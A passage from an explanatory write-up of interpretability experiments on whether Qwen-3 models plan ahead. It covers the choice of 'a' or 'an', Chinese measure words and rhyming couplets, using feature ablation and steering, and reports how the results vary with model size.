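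Chance matches are a much smaller problem here because there is only one target word. Hanna and Ameisen kept at most 7,500 features in each circuit, and Qwen-3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. If each feature's top-ten list were random, only about 0.5 features per circuit would include the planned word by chance. The rule also accepts the beginning of the word, which makes chance matches more likely. They don't give a minimum length, which could matter because "an" is both the beginning of "anchor" and the correct article before it.

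To test the planning features, they set them to zero in sentences where the model had chosen the right article. This made "an" less likely when it was correct. In sentences where the model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features' activity by five, which made "an" much more likely when it was correct. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

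As a baseline, they repeated both tests with the same number of features chosen at random from those active at the last word. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help. This rules out that disturbing any features in the same number would have produced the improvement. However, the random features were not matched for strength, so a stricter baseline would use equally active features that promote some other noun.

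Another check addresses the problem with "anchor". The researchers changed the planning features while freezing all other features, so that the planning features could affect the article only directly. The effects became much weaker, which means the planning features work largely through later features that promote "a" or "an" and are not just article features that the rule mislabelled.

The results varied with the size of the model:

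| Model size (parameters) | Chose "an" when it was correct | Planning features active when "an" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often in the larger model | Many when the model chose correctly, far fewer when it didn't |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many in both cases |

A task with "is" and "are" gave similar results. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", the models performed worse, the rule found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. If the rule mostly picked up chance matches, it should have found about as many in Spanish as in English.

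In a further test with ten Chinese sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, comparable to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", so changing the planned noun should change the measure word. The smallest model switched to the expected measure word in about 20% of cases, and the largest in 52%. Random disturbance would be unlikely to produce one specific word so often. However, the horizon in all these tasks is very short, because the planned noun comes almost immediately after the article, verb or measure word.

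### Weak planning in couplets

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen searched the end of the first line for features of the rhyme's sound, using another automatic rule based on the ten tokens that most activated each feature. Those tokens had to be short and varied, and at least seven had to start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features they found and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 14-billion model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a success rate of about 60% on ordinary couplets. The features at the end of the first line therefore influence a word several tokens later.

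There was little sign that the model prepared for that word. The researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. If the steered line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing that line.

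Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of preparation with a different test, and their models also included Qwen-3. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word rhymed with the removed line more often than chance. The topic may explain part of this, since a first line about the night can lead to "light" without any plan to rhyme. In their interventions, Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that their rule found, and they acknowledge that it misses many, whereas Maar and colleagues shifted all of the activity at one position and layer.

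Some couplets from the larger Qwen-3 models did involve features for one specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued ordinary children's stories. They counted how often the output contained the word, was coherent and had new wording that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions.
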